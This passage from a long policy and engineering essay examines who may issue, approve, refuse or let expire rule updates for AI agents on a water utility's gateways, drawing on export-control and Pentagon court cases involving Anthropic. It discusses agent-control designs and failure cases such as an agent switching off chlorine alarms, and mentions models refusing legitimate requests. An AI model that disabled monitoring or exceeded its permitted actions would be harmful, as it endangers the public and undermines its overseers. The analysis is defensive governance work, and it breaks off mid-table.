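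At a plant with a separate gas alarm, where the agent cannot reach any monitoring settings, a dangerous event might be a hundred times less likely. The update would then save five cents a day and take 5,000 days, or almost 14 years, to repay its cost. The operator could reasonably cancel the special visit and install the update the next time someone goes there for another reason.

These calculations should not be the only basis for a decision when someone could die. Plants normally set a limit on the acceptable risk of a death, then use costs to choose among the options within that limit. If a chlorine alarm might be off, staff should restore it immediately, whatever the break-even time.

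A decision not to install also depends on facts that can change. For the plant with the separate gas alarm, the deferral record should state that the decision holds only while that alarm works and the agent cannot reach the monitoring settings. An engineer who later plans to give the agent a new maintenance tool can then see from the record that the operator has to reconsider the update first.

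## Who may issue, approve and refuse an update

An operator can defer an update only if nobody else can install it without the operator's consent. The right to install updates affects more than safety, because a channel that delivers a new alarm rule could also deliver one that blocks a competitor's spare parts. People who object to outside control of their machines often appeal to sovereignty, which may mean a person's control of their own machine, an organisation's control of its operations, or a state's independence from foreign suppliers.

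### Other uses of an update right

*AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025), a review of how to govern AI on personal hardware, reports that people run models locally for privacy and to avoid depending on a provider that could raise prices, restrict access or end the service. They also do so because hosted models refuse some legitimate requests, including ones about education and political organising. A publisher that could change the rules on someone's laptop could bring back those refusals, or steer the owner's agent towards products it sells.

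Companies have already used remote control of customers' devices for purposes other than safety. In 2009, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindle e-readers after finding that the seller did not hold the rights. In 2016, many HP printers began to reject ink cartridges with other companies' chips because of a feature HP called "dynamic security".

An organisation has more at stake, because a supplier that can stop the organisation's equipment has leverage in any dispute over payment, repairs or territory. In November 2024, some solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and elsewhere. (An inverter converts a solar panel's output into electricity the grid can use.) Reuters later reported that somebody had disabled them from China, and that the incident led to a commercial dispute between Deye and Sol-Ark, an American company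 that sells Deye's inverters under its own brand.

States worry that a foreign supplier has to obey a foreign government. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where outside signals could not reach them. Yutong, the Chinese maker of one bus, could access its battery and power controls over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults, so in theory it could also have stopped the bus. Ruter did not find that Yutong had misused its access. The other bus, from the Dutch maker VDL, could not receive software over the air. Among other protections, Ruter proposed delaying incoming signals and inspecting updates before they reached a bus.

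Lithuania passed a law in 2024 that in effect bars Chinese companies from remotely controlling larger solar, wind and battery installations. But the risk extends beyond Chinese companies. The consultancy DNV estimated in 2025 that an attacker who controlled three gigawatts of inverters could seriously affect Europe's grid, and more than a dozen manufacturers, some of them Western, each had more than that installed.

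Protecting a state's sovereignty can reduce owners' sovereignty over their own equipment. Lithuania's law makes the state safer by limiting who owners may choose to maintain their equipment. If a national body had to approve the rules on every laptop, the country would depend less on foreign publishers, but its government would gain a say in what people's agents could do.

### The order that took two models offline

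On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence to export either model or give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled access to both models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as DW reported, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

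Few people had to agree to the order. A senior Commerce official told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)). Outsiders could not easily check the reasons for the order, because the government had not published the letter when Just Security analysed it. Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026), an opinionated commentary, alleges that the motive was an old political grudge. Hendrix (2026) is more concerned with the process, and argues in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* that the episode shows the industry needs a more stable regulatory system.

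Anthropic could withdraw the models quickly because customers reached them through services it could switch off. A model stored on a gateway would have kept running. The table separates the powers that come with hosting from those that come with updates.

| What the supplier can do | Hosted model | Local agent, operator installs updates | Local agent, publisher pushes updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | At once | No | When the device next connects |
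| Change its rules without consent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Read its requests | Often | No, unless the operator shares them | Only if the software reports them |
| Influence the next version | Yes | Yes, if the operator installs it | Yes |

An export order could still affect a local agent, but more slowly. The June letter covered transfers of the models themselves, so a similar order could prevent a publisher from sending a new model to a foreign operator. It is less clear whether it could also cover a few lines of action rules. Under such an order, the utility's C1 gateways would keep their local agents but could lose their cloud fallback the same day.

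### The Pentagon's dispute over a supplier's influence

The last row of the table was central to a court case about whether a supplier has dangerous power over a model it cannot access. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, and on 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

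The government feared that Anthropic might "pull the plug" because of its views on AI safety, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic replied in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the government had installed it in a secure system.

#### The California ruling

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that account of the technology in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), noting that nobody disputed that the limits on use were purely contractual or that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The installed models were static. To change one, Anthropic had to train a new model and supply it as a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before use.

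The government then changed its argument. In mid-March, a senior official warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. In his next statement, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. The government's later filings focused on a "poisoned" new version of Claude.

Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government on 27 August. The law at issue concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no reason to expect sabotage from a company that had argued openly about its contract. She also said that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into their updates. The only difference was that Anthropic had questioned the Pentagon and explained its refusal in public.

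#### The appeals ruling and the dissent

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, applying a 2018 law with a broader definition of supply-chain risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling a product skilfully, and "deny" to mean declining to allow its function. Neither definition required a bad motive, so the court considered Anthropic's actions and not its reasons for them.

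The majority also answered the argument that Anthropic had no kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges reasoned that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". The court noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The California order describes one such episode, in which a health agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version. Anthropic worked with its partners to resolve the problem.

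Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at deliberate subversion by deceptive means, so it would not cover a supplier that openly enforces its contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, a supplier willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes a security risk by definition.

The two rulings apply different laws, so they conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The appeals court said it did not disagree with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

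#### What the dispute implies for updates

The majority had a good point that a customer who will eventually need the next version is exposed to its supplier's choices, even if the supplier cannot change the current one. But a customer can protect itself by testing each version and rejecting bad ones, and how well this works depends on the alternatives. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. An operator that needs six months to change publishers can refuse one bad update fairly comfortably but cannot keep refusing every update for long.

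An operator can vet a rule set more easily than a model, because its engineers can read the rules before accepting them. In its brief, Anthropic suggested acceptance criteria and operational controls for specific uses as less drastic remedies than exclusion. The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's preference for exclusion, but a utility without the Pentagon's resources would probably find acceptance tests much cheaper.

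The parties also disagreed about emergencies. A Pentagon official said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. Anthropic denied wanting a veto over operations and offered contract language to rule one out. Whichever account is correct, a pumping station's operator should not need the publisher's permission to restart a pump in an emergency.

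### Six ways to divide the power

| Arrangement | Who can change the rules alone | Who can block a change | Speed | Likely failure under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher push | The publisher | Nobody, unless the operator disconnects | Minutes for online devices | A mistake, theft or government order affects every device |
| Operator pull | Nobody, if the publisher must sign | The publisher or the operator | From hours to never | Busy staff leave old rules in place |
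| Operator countersignature | Nobody | The publisher or the operator | Hours, if signers are on call | Signers approve without reading, or nobody is available |
| National or sector body reviews and re-signs | Nobody, if the body cannot write rules | The publisher or the body | Days or weeks | A government tells the body what to block |
| Several competing publishers | Depends on how the operator combines them | Depends on how the operator combines them | As fast as the first or second publisher | Every publisher relies on the same mistaken report |
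| User-configured runtime environment | The user | The user | Immediate, if the user acts | The user removes protections, or somebody forces a change |

Publisher push is the fastest method, but the CrowdStrike outage showed how quickly it can spread a faulty update. It also offers no protection against an order like the one in June, because a publisher that has to obey can update every device without anyone else's agreement. Operator pull removes that danger but depends on busy people to start each update. Both pull and countersignature require the operator to accept an update before it takes effect, but with countersignature the device enforces this requirement. A stolen publisher key is therefore not enough to install an update, provided that the operator keeps its own key on a separate machine.

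#### A national or sector body

A small water company may have nobody who can judge a rule set. A sector body could review each update once for 50 companies and add its signature. The main cost is delay. With the earlier figure of €5 per gateway for each day of waiting, a five-day review would cost the utility €40,000 across its 1,600 online gateways:

5 × €5 × 1,600 = €40,000

The body would also be an obvious target for political pressure. If it could write and sign rules without a publisher, a minister could use it to change what agents do throughout a country. Letting it only approve or reject rules that others write would be safer, though it could still withhold a protection by rejecting it. The June order suggests that the body's head can act without consulting anyone, in which case its signature would add very little independent judgement. Requiring agreement from two institutions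 with different superiors would help, as would publishing every refusal with its reasons.

#### Competing publishers

An operator could subscribe to several publishers, much as some email services combine several lists of spam senders. The result depends on how the operator combines their updates. Suppose each of three publishers has a 60% chance of covering a new danger within a week and a 1% chance of wrongly blocking a particular legitimate action, and that their errors are independent.

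| Rule for combining | Chance of covering the danger | Chance of wrongly blocking the action |
|---|---|---|
| One publisher only | 60% | 1% |
| Block if any of the three says so | 94% | 3% |
| Block if at least two of the three say so | 65% | 0.03% |

The "any" rule lets a single publisher disable an agent. Under the "two" rule, a compromised publisher can do little alone, but a danger that only one publisher has noticed goes unaddressed. The operator could use the "any" rule for an agent that drafts reports and the "two" rule for one that controls pumps. Publishers read many of the same incident reports, so their errors would overlap, which would reduce the benefit of having several. The market might also be too small to support three publishers who know about pumping stations.

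#### Ethical runtime environments

*AI Goes Off the Grid* proposes "configurable safe runtime environments" for local AI, also called ethical runtime environments. A runtime environment is the software in which a model runs, so it can apply limits without changing the model. If the environment were user-configured, a laptop's owner would choose those limits. A parent might choose strict limits for a family computer, while a security researcher might allow the agent to handle malicious code.

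This gives an individual the most control, and no distant company or ministry can change the settings. However, it gives little protection against the user. The same review reports that researchers removed almost all the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. Someone prepared to do that would choose an environment with no limits. Other people may also pressure the user. An employer could insist on settings that record everything, and a government could make one configuration compulsory.

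Most users would probably keep the default settings, so whoever writes them has much of the power the design is meant to give users. A consumer group could offer its own settings as an alternative to the manufacturer's. Users would still need a way to receive new rules, so this arrangement works best combined with pull updates or competing publishers.

### Whether an operator should be able to refuse

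The operator knows things about the site that the publisher cannot know. A rule that looks harmless to the publisher may prevent an agent from restarting the only pump that supplies a hospital. The operator also answers for the machine, and it would be unfair to hold the operator responsible for an accident caused by a rule the operator could not reject.

Someone who can read the rules and refuse them may also be the last defence when a thief, a dishonest employee or a government controls the publisher's key. Even a few refusals help, because the fleet is less likely to fail everywhere on the same day if some sites wait.

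There is also a practical reason to let operators reject individual rules. An operator that cannot reject one bad rule may well cut the connection or remove the mediator, and lose all the good rules too.

One argument against allowing refusal is that it can endanger people who had no say in it. If a utility's agent silences a chlorine alarm, the leak may injure neighbours who have never heard of the agent. They cannot protect themselves by inspecting the rule set or moving away whenever the utility postpones an update.

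A utility that doesn't bear the full cost of a dangerous event has a financial reason to delay an update for too long. The earlier break-even calculation justified up to 20 days of testing, with each day of waiting costing €5 per gateway. If the utility pays only a tenth of the cost of a dangerous event and its customers and neighbours bear the rest, waiting costs the utility only €0.50 per gateway per day, so its own break-even time is 200 days. It could delay for six months and still be acting in its own financial interest.

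Old rules often stay in place because nobody had time to install the new ones, rather than because anyone decided to refuse them. The arguments about local knowledge do not justify this kind of delay.

The danger to outsiders justifies requiring the operator to deal with it, but not necessarily by installing a particular file. A plant that removes its agents' access to monitoring protects its neighbours just as well as one that installs the new rule, as long as the removal covers every route. The operator should be able to refuse the update if it can show equivalent protection, much as grid companies may adopt a dated plan instead of installing a patch. If it can't, it should stop the dangerous use of the agent until it can.

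The right to refuse an update should be broader where only the operator is at risk. Someone whose laptop agent might delete their own photographs can reasonably decline an update for any reason. They have a weaker claim to refuse if an attacker could use the agent to send malware to others.

### Installing restrictions automatically

One compromise is to install restrictions automatically and ask for consent only when an update loosens a rule. For action rules, a device can enforce this with Zhan and colleagues' test for tightened policies. This would limit what someone could do with a stolen key, and urgent protections could be installed without waiting for a manager to approve them.

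The compromise assumes that taking permissions away is harmless. Restrictions can disable equipment, as a ban on pump restarts would, but they can also do damage that looks less like sabotage:

- **Censorship.** A publisher could send a laptop assistant a list of forbidden websites as protection against fraud and include a newspaper or a political party. The assistant would lose a permission and gain none.
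- **Steering.** If an agent may order parts from three suppliers and an update forbids two, the agent will order from the third. The publisher has chosen the supplier without granting a single new permission.
- **Concealment.** A rule that stops an agent from sending fault reports could hide the effects of every other rule.

Small errors can also accumulate, because restrictions arrive automatically while their removal needs consent. Suppose that each weekly update wrongly blocks 0.5% of the legitimate actions that remain. After a year, the agent can do only about 77% of its legitimate work:

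0.995⁵² ≈ 0.77

No single update would look alarming. The compromise, under which a supplier could only add restrictions, would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute either. The supplier could still decline to allow a function, which the appeals court's majority counted as a way of denying it.

#### Setting an upper and a lower limit

The compromise works better if the operator signs two lists of its own. Let *B* be the set of actions allowed by the last rule set it approved, and *N*, as before, the set of necessary actions. A device accepts a new set of allowed actions *A*′ automatically only if:

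*N* ⊆ *A*′ ⊆ *B*

Comparing updates with *B* rather than with the version the device is running can prevent delays in correcting a faulty update. In the earlier example, version 42 accidentally blocked pump restarts at some plants, and version 43 restored them while still banning agents from switching off monitoring. Under the simple compromise, version 42 would install automatically, but version 43 would need consent because it loosens a rule. At a plant with no night staff, the pump might stay off until morning. If *B* is version 41, which the operator had approved, version 43 also installs automatically, because it allows nothing that version 41 did not.

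The drawback is that *B* still contains the old permissions until the operator approves the new protection. Until then, somebody with the publisher's key could copy version 41's rules into a file with a higher number, and devices would accept it. Once the operator approves version 43, *B* shrinks to match and devices would reject such a file, so the operator has a good reason to review automatic changes promptly.

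An automatic restriction should also lapse unless the operator confirms it, and the operator should be able to reverse it immediately without the publisher's help. These conditions limit the harm from restrictions that *N* does not cover.

| Update | Simple compromise | With both limits, expiry and reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Require approval to switch monitoring off | Installs | Installs, and lapses unless confirmed |
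| Ban pump restarts | Installs | The device rejects it, because *N* includes restarts |
| Ban two of three parts suppliers | Installs | Installs, and lapses unless confirmed |
| Block a newspaper on a laptop | Installs | Installs, but the owner can reverse it |
| Lift a faulty ban that the operator never approved | Waits for consent | Installs |
| Give the agent a new power | Waits for consent | Waits for consent |

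An update that blocks a newspaper remains a problem, because a laptop's owner may never notice that the site is blocked or may confirm every message without reading it. A plain notice naming each newly blocked site would help, as would a public release log that journalists and researchers can search. Updates to filter models are even harder to govern, because the device cannot check whether they meet either limit. A cautious operator would test each filter update before approving it, or allow automatic updates only for agents whose mistakes are easy to undo.

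### An arrangement for the water utility

The utility would do best with an operator countersignature and a narrow exception for emergencies. Its own staff know the plants, but the people at risk include customers and neighbours, so neither the publisher nor one plant manager should decide everything alone. The utility could authorise five staff to sign, at least two of them from operations, and divide the powers like this:

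| Decision | Who decides | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Tested restriction | The publisher and two authorised staff | Staged release |
| Emergency restriction | The publisher alone | Stays within both limits, starts on 20 gateways, and lapses after 72 hours unless two staff confirm it |
| New permission, or a change to *N* | The publisher and two authorised staff | Somebody at the plant also turns the key switch |
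| The utility's own restriction | Two authorised staff | Passes the golden pool and leaves *N* intact |
| Refusal at one plant | The plant manager, or the utility's safety manager if outsiders could be hurt | A written reason, equivalent protection and a review date |

Having five possible signers matters for speed. If each has a 70% chance of being reachable within an hour, the chance that at least two are reachable is:

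1 − 0.3⁵ − 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.97

With only two authorised people, both would have to answer, and the chance of that would be 49%. The real chance with five would be somewhat below 97%, because storms and public holidays affect everyone at once. The utility should allow for these events when it schedules on-call staff.

On the first day of the alarm case, the publisher could issue an emergency ban on switching off monitoring. It would run the golden pool, try the ban on 20 gateways and then extend it to the other online gateways. This would protect gateways where the operator had not managed to remove the agents' access. Two staff would have three days to confirm the ban or let it lapse. By day 7, the tested rule, with the usual two countersignatures, would replace the ban.

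The emergency power would not suit the other 400 gateways. On a gateway that synchronises monthly, a 72-hour ban could expire weeks before the confirmation could arrive. For these gateways and those updated by hand, the utility should countersign the tested rule first and keep its temporary measures in place until the rule arrives.

Suppose the manager of a plant with chlorine tanks wants to refuse the rule because it delays maintenance at night. A leak could injure people outside the plant, so the decision belongs to the safety manager. The refusal could stand if the agent had no access to the alarm settings and a separate gas alarm was working. Otherwise, the plant would have to install the rule or stop using the agent near the chlorine equipment. A sector body could receive a copy of the record and question it, but could not install anything.

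The utility's power to sign its own restrictions protects it if the publisher goes bankrupt or a foreign government bars the publisher from supplying it. Two engineers could still write a rule against a newly discovered danger, test it and send it to every online gateway. They could not easily replace a filter model that way, so the utility should find out in advance which protections it can maintain without the publisher.

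## Running when updates are late or have stopped

A utility that can sign its own restrictions still has to get them onto its gateways. The 300 gateways that synchronise monthly and the 100 that wait for a visit will run for weeks on rules that may be out of date. If the publisher goes out of business, the other 1,600 could also be left running on outdated rules. The utility has to decide in advance what an agent may do as its rules get older.

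Researchers have paid little attention to agents that keep running when updates are late or have stopped. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with an agent's authority. Those works describe ways to grant and check a permission, but almost no ways to withdraw one or let it expire.

### What an isolated gateway can know

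A sequence number blocks older rule sets, but it doesn't show whether a gateway on version 41 is up to date or the publisher has reached version 50. An expiry date helps only if the gateway's clock is right. According to Uptane's deployment guide, a device whose clock is too far ahead treats valid updates as expired and refuses them, while a clock that is too far behind allows an attacker to keep the device on old files.

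For devices without a secure clock, Uptane recommends a time server. The device sends a one-time token, and the server signs and returns the token and the current time. The device accepts the response only if the time is later than the last one it accepted. An attacker who stole the server's key could still make every file look expired or an expired file look current.

An air-gapped gateway cannot reach a time server, but it can calculate the minimum time that has passed since it last received a signed time. Suppose a technician gives it a signed time on 1 March and it runs for 40 of the next 60 days. It can confirm only that at least 40 days have passed, so a 60-day limit would take effect 20 days late. The agent could do nothing while the gateway was off, so the delay matters less than it seems.

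An intruder with full control of the operating system could reset an ordinary clock. *A Hybrid Edge-Cloud Architecture for Low-Latency Entitlement Verification in Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) assumes such an intruder and rejects old files by using an increase-only counter in protected hardware. The counter shows the order of events but not how much time has passed. A gateway that needs a trustworthy expiry date should therefore also have a battery-powered clock in protected hardware.

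Another option is to limit a permission by the number of actions instead of by time. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) simulated an agent that kept working after an authority had withdrawn its permission. At 100 operations per unit of time, a lease of 60 units let through 6,000 unauthorised operations, while a budget of 50 operations let through 50. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but the idea suits a gateway without a good clock. An agent that normally takes 500 actions a day could have a budget of 15,000, which would last about 30 days. If a fault made it work ten times as fast, the budget would last three days. However, anyone who can keep the agent busy can use up its budget.

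The age of a rule set should count from the day the publisher last confirmed it, because an update may spend two weeks on a memory stick before anyone installs it. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for checking who may authorise a transaction, uses a similar test for cached information:

current time − time of issue ≤ min(limit for this level of risk, limit set by the authority)

The protocol tests the underlying evidence separately because a recent statement can rest on old facts. Rule sets could have the same problem. If a publisher's server automatically re-signs an unchanged file every night, the signature shows that nobody has withdrawn the rules, but not that anybody has read the latest incident reports.

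### Four responses to expired rules

The mildest response is to let the agent keep running and raise an alarm. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a product that checks agents' actions against a central policy service. If the service does not respond, the product by default lets the action run and records that the check was missed, even for agents whose rules are supposed to be enforced. Its documentation recommends refusing the action for those agents, but an operator has to turn that setting on. A warning is enough for an agent that drafts reports, but it gives little protection at a plant where nobody is reading the warnings.

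A more useful response is to remove the riskiest tools first. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives every permission its own time limit and removes it from the agent's list when the limit passes, so an expired permission cannot satisfy a rule by mistake. For networks of agents, *OpenAgenet* (2026) similarly lets a service show old data labeled with its age during an outage, but requires it to reject or suspend high-risk actions it cannot verify.

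Some commercial products already work this way. Azure Local, which runs cloud-style servers on a customer's own premises, must synchronise with Microsoft at least once every 30 days. If it misses that deadline, existing virtual machines keep running normally, but the customer cannot create new ones until it synchronises again.

Requiring human approval for every change keeps the agent useful where someone is available, but the approver needs to know which failures to look for. A technician who has not heard about the silenced-alarm failure may well approve the request that causes it.

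The strictest response is to stop running, and *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) gives the best security reason for doing so. Its software refuses requests when it cannot reach the service that lists revoked certificates, because otherwise an attacker could cut the connection and use a certificate that the owner had already revoked.

Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, goes further and argues that in safety-critical regulated settings, halting an agent is always better than letting it run on an old policy. For healthcare, Sharma proposes checking the policy every 60 seconds and halting the agent if a network failure lasts longer than that. Sharma calculates that 5,000 medical agents, each making 100 recommendations an hour, would make 168 million recommendations during a 14-day delay in a policy update. But that total counts every recommendation as unsafe, and most would presumably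 be the same under the new policy. The 60-second limit would also let anyone who can disrupt a hospital's network for just over a minute stop all its agents.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots, is a sensible compromise. When its information is out of date, it rejects ordinary actions but still allows a small set of emergency actions that the robot's owner has approved in advance, such as stopping movement, returning to a safe position or calling for help. The water utility's equivalent is *N*, the list of necessary actions, which includes restarting a pump because a stopped pump is often less safe than a running one.

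An old rule set may still work, so a gateway could also retest it by running the golden pool. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) proposes a similar approach for agents in a company's catalogue. An agent that has gone too long without an evaluation is labelled "stale" and automatically retested, and the company begins to retire it only if it fails. Retesting a rule set would reveal whether a new tool had broken an old rule, but not dangers discovered elsewhere after the pool was written.

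### Microsoft's lease and Google's smaller model

Microsoft's approach to AI on customers' own hardware, published in September 2026, treats the release of model weights, keys and data to a device as a renewable lease. The lease ends when fresh evidence about the device no longer matches its approved state. Disconnected sites cannot rely on live threat detection, policy updates or revocation from the cloud, so they have to verify and enforce everything locally. Microsoft recommends running risky operations only on hardware that can protect the assets and prove its condition. Otherwise, the site should postpone the operation or check the device again first.

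A lease of this kind detects changes to a device, so it can miss a device that is still running old rules. A gateway running a perfect copy of version 41 would pass every check unless somebody removed version 41 from the list of approved states. At an air-gapped plant, a small server on the internal network could hold that list and renew the leases. Staff would have to update the server by hand, but this is still easier than updating 40 gateways one by one. The lease also needs its own time limit, in case the list gets old.

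Google's proposals focus more on keeping the agent working. Meyer and Larmanjat (2026), in *Disconnected but resilient*, recommend that an agent use a large model in the cloud while it has a connection and switch to a smaller local one when the connection fails, without losing the context of its task. If a sensor stops sending data, the agent should recognise the gap instead of inventing readings. A separate circuit breaker between the model and its tools forces the agent into a safe state if it attempts something outside its limits. Meyer and Larmanjat also want operators to be able to patch or halt a misbehaving agent at a disconnected site, but do not explain how.

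Switching to a smaller model doesn't update old rules and could make them less adequate. If the publisher tested the rule set with the large model, the small one may propose actions that the tests never covered. An operator that uses this fallback should test the rules with both models, and could remove some of the agent's permissions whenever the smaller model takes over. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) states the general principle that a lease, a list of capabilities and a class of risk should all limit what an agent does offline.

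### How expiry becomes an off switch

If an agent stops when its rules expire, the publisher that signs the renewals can stop it by not issuing one. The operator's right to refuse updates doesn't help, because there is no update to refuse. The publisher might withhold a renewal deliberately, in a commercial dispute or under a government order. The agent would also stop, without anyone intending it, if the publisher went bankrupt or its signing server failed.

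If the utility's 1,600 online gateways depend on a timestamp that lasts two days, a failure of the signing service would also stop them all at once, about 48 hours later, at every plant that has them. An attacker with a stolen key could do nothing worse.

Suddenly losing an agent is most dangerous where people have come to depend on it. For example, a hospital might use an agent to read laboratory results and alert the doctor on call when one is life-threatening. The agent then serves as a safety system, even though no one designed it as one. If it halts at midnight because its rules have expired, a dangerous potassium result may sit unread until morning. Moran and colleagues describe the same danger with updates, which may make a system unsafe by removing a feature that its owner uses for safety, even if the manufacturer never intended that use.

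CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to make sure AI systems can fail without disrupting critical operations, and to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. A plant that has not run its pumps by hand for two years does not really have a manual fallback, so the utility should practise running without its agents, perhaps for one shift every three months. The agencies recommend asking suppliers whether their products can work without continuous access to the supplier's cloud, and they want the operator to control when AI features switch off.

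Three precautions would remove most of the danger. The operator should set the expiry periods and be able to extend them with its own signature. The actions in *N* should never expire. A permission should not lapse halfway through a task, such as moving water from one tank to another, if stopping there would be worse than finishing.

### Updates that arrive by hand

Someone has to carry each update to the isolated gateways on a memory stick, which is itself a risk. WaterISAC, the water industry's security information centre, warned in *New NIST Guide for OT Environments* (2025) that such devices are useful to utilities but still dangerous.

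NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) recommends that an organisation buy and label its own drives, treat everyone else's as untrusted, and allow only named people to use drives for stated purposes. Staff should scan a drive for malware before and after use, reformat it before using it on different equipment, and keep it locked away. Computers should not run files automatically when somebody plugs a drive in.

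*Offline Updates* (Oster and Wise, 2021) extends Uptane to devices that cannot contact an update server. Updates arrive on a drive that carries the update files, every root file ever issued, the latest signed lists of approved files, and exactly one list of what to install. The device loads the most recent time it can trust, then runs Uptane's usual checks with small changes. It stops if the list of what to install includes more than one file for the same component, because it would have no way to tell which to install.

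Ordinary expiry periods can be too short for updates carried by hand. In an example from Red Hat, TUF's timestamp lasts ten days and the other files last 26 weeks, so a drive that spent 11 days in transit would carry an expired timestamp. Oster and Wise therefore give hand-carried updates their own expiry dates. They suggest about two weeks where technicians can fetch new files often, and perhaps a year or more where a company posts drives to its customers.

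The short period is much safer because a withdrawal may not reach an isolated device. If a technician lost a drive containing the faulty version 42, a gateway on version 41 would still accept that version even after the publisher released version 43. With a two-week expiry, the gateway would reject it within 14 days, provided the gateway's clock is right.

A visit to one of the utility's isolated gateways could go like this:

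1. An engineer copies the signed update to an encrypted drive that the utility owns, compares the hash with the publisher's, and records the drive's serial number.
2. An authorised technician carries the drive to the plant in a locked case and scans it on a separate computer there.
3. The technician gives the gateway a signed current time, then lets it check and install the update.
4. The technician tries to make the agent switch off a test alarm, and checks that it can still restart a pump.
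5. The gateway writes a signed report of its new version to a second drive, which the technician scans and takes back.

Without the last step, the central inventory would still show the old rules, because under Oster and Wise's method a device sends no version report during an offline update. The utility's record should also list the technician, the drive, the gateway, and the date and time. If a drive later proves to be infected, staff can find every machine it was plugged into.

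### When the publisher disappears

Some products lose their publisher. In April 2022 Insteon, an American maker of smart-home equipment, shut down its servers without warning. Customers could no longer control their lights and heating through the company's app, although switches linked directly to each other kept working. Some customers connected their equipment to free software that they ran at home. In June, a small group of customers bought the company and restarted the servers.

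A government can also stop a publisher that is still in business from sending updates. In June 2024, the US Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, and from 29 September the company could no longer send updates to its American customers. Shortly before the deadline, Kaspersky replaced its program on many customers' machines with UltraAV, from an American company. Some customers complained that the new program had appeared without their consent.

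An operator has four main ways to prepare, and EU rules on minimum support periods only postpone the need for them.

| Preparation | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Source-code escrow | An independent company stores the publisher's source code and releases it if the publisher fails or ends support | Devices reject anything the operator cannot sign, and the stored copy may be old |
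| Transfer of signing keys | A successor can send updates to existing devices | The successor gains the publisher's power over every device |
| Community maintenance | Users share the work of finding dangers and writing rules | Nobody has a duty to respond by a deadline |
| Planned retirement | The operator replaces the agent or removes its powers by a set date | Replacement costs money and needs time |

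Escrow is most useful when it covers more than the source code. For a rule set, the deposit should include the test pools, the mediator's code and instructions for building each version. For a filter model, it should include the weights and the training data, though few utilities could retrain the model even with both. Sanctions might prevent a foreign escrow company from releasing the deposit, so the utility should choose one in its own country.

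The keys need a separate arrangement because TUF requires the old root keys to approve new ones. If a publisher disappears without signing a handover, its devices can't accept a successor. To prevent this, the publisher could sign a handover file in advance and put it in escrow. Devices accept only the next root file in the sequence, so the publisher would have to prepare a new handover file every time it changed its root keys. The handover can still work after a device's current root file has expired, because the device looks for newer root files before it checks expiry. The handover file is as dangerous as a key, so the escrow company should need the operator's agreement to release it.

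Moran and colleagues recommend that the last firmware for an abandoned device have no expiry date, since nobody will be there to renew it. Applied to an agent, that advice would leave every permission in force indefinitely while new dangers accumulated. A final rule set should therefore permit only reading, writing reports and the actions in *N*. An operator with its own engineers could permit more actions later.

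Community maintenance is a reasonable choice for assistants on laptops, which have many users and pose a risk mainly to their owners. It suits pumping stations less well because restoring service could take too long. Insteon's customers needed about two months to restore the service that controlled their light switches. The utility would do better to combine escrow and a handover file with a retirement date, so that it has time to choose a replacement.

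### A timetable for 400 gateways

The utility can now set a maximum rule age for its slower gateways. Suppose the publisher confirms each day that the current permissions are still acceptable, and each permission's age counts from its latest confirmation. If a gateway synchronises every 31 days and receives a confirmation up to a day old, its permissions can reach an age of 32 days in normal use. If staff visit each isolated gateway every 60 days with a drive that expires after 14 days, the permissions there can reach 74 days. The first limits below are slightly above these figures.

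| Powers the agent loses | 300 monthly gateways | 100 hand-updated gateways |
|---|---|---|
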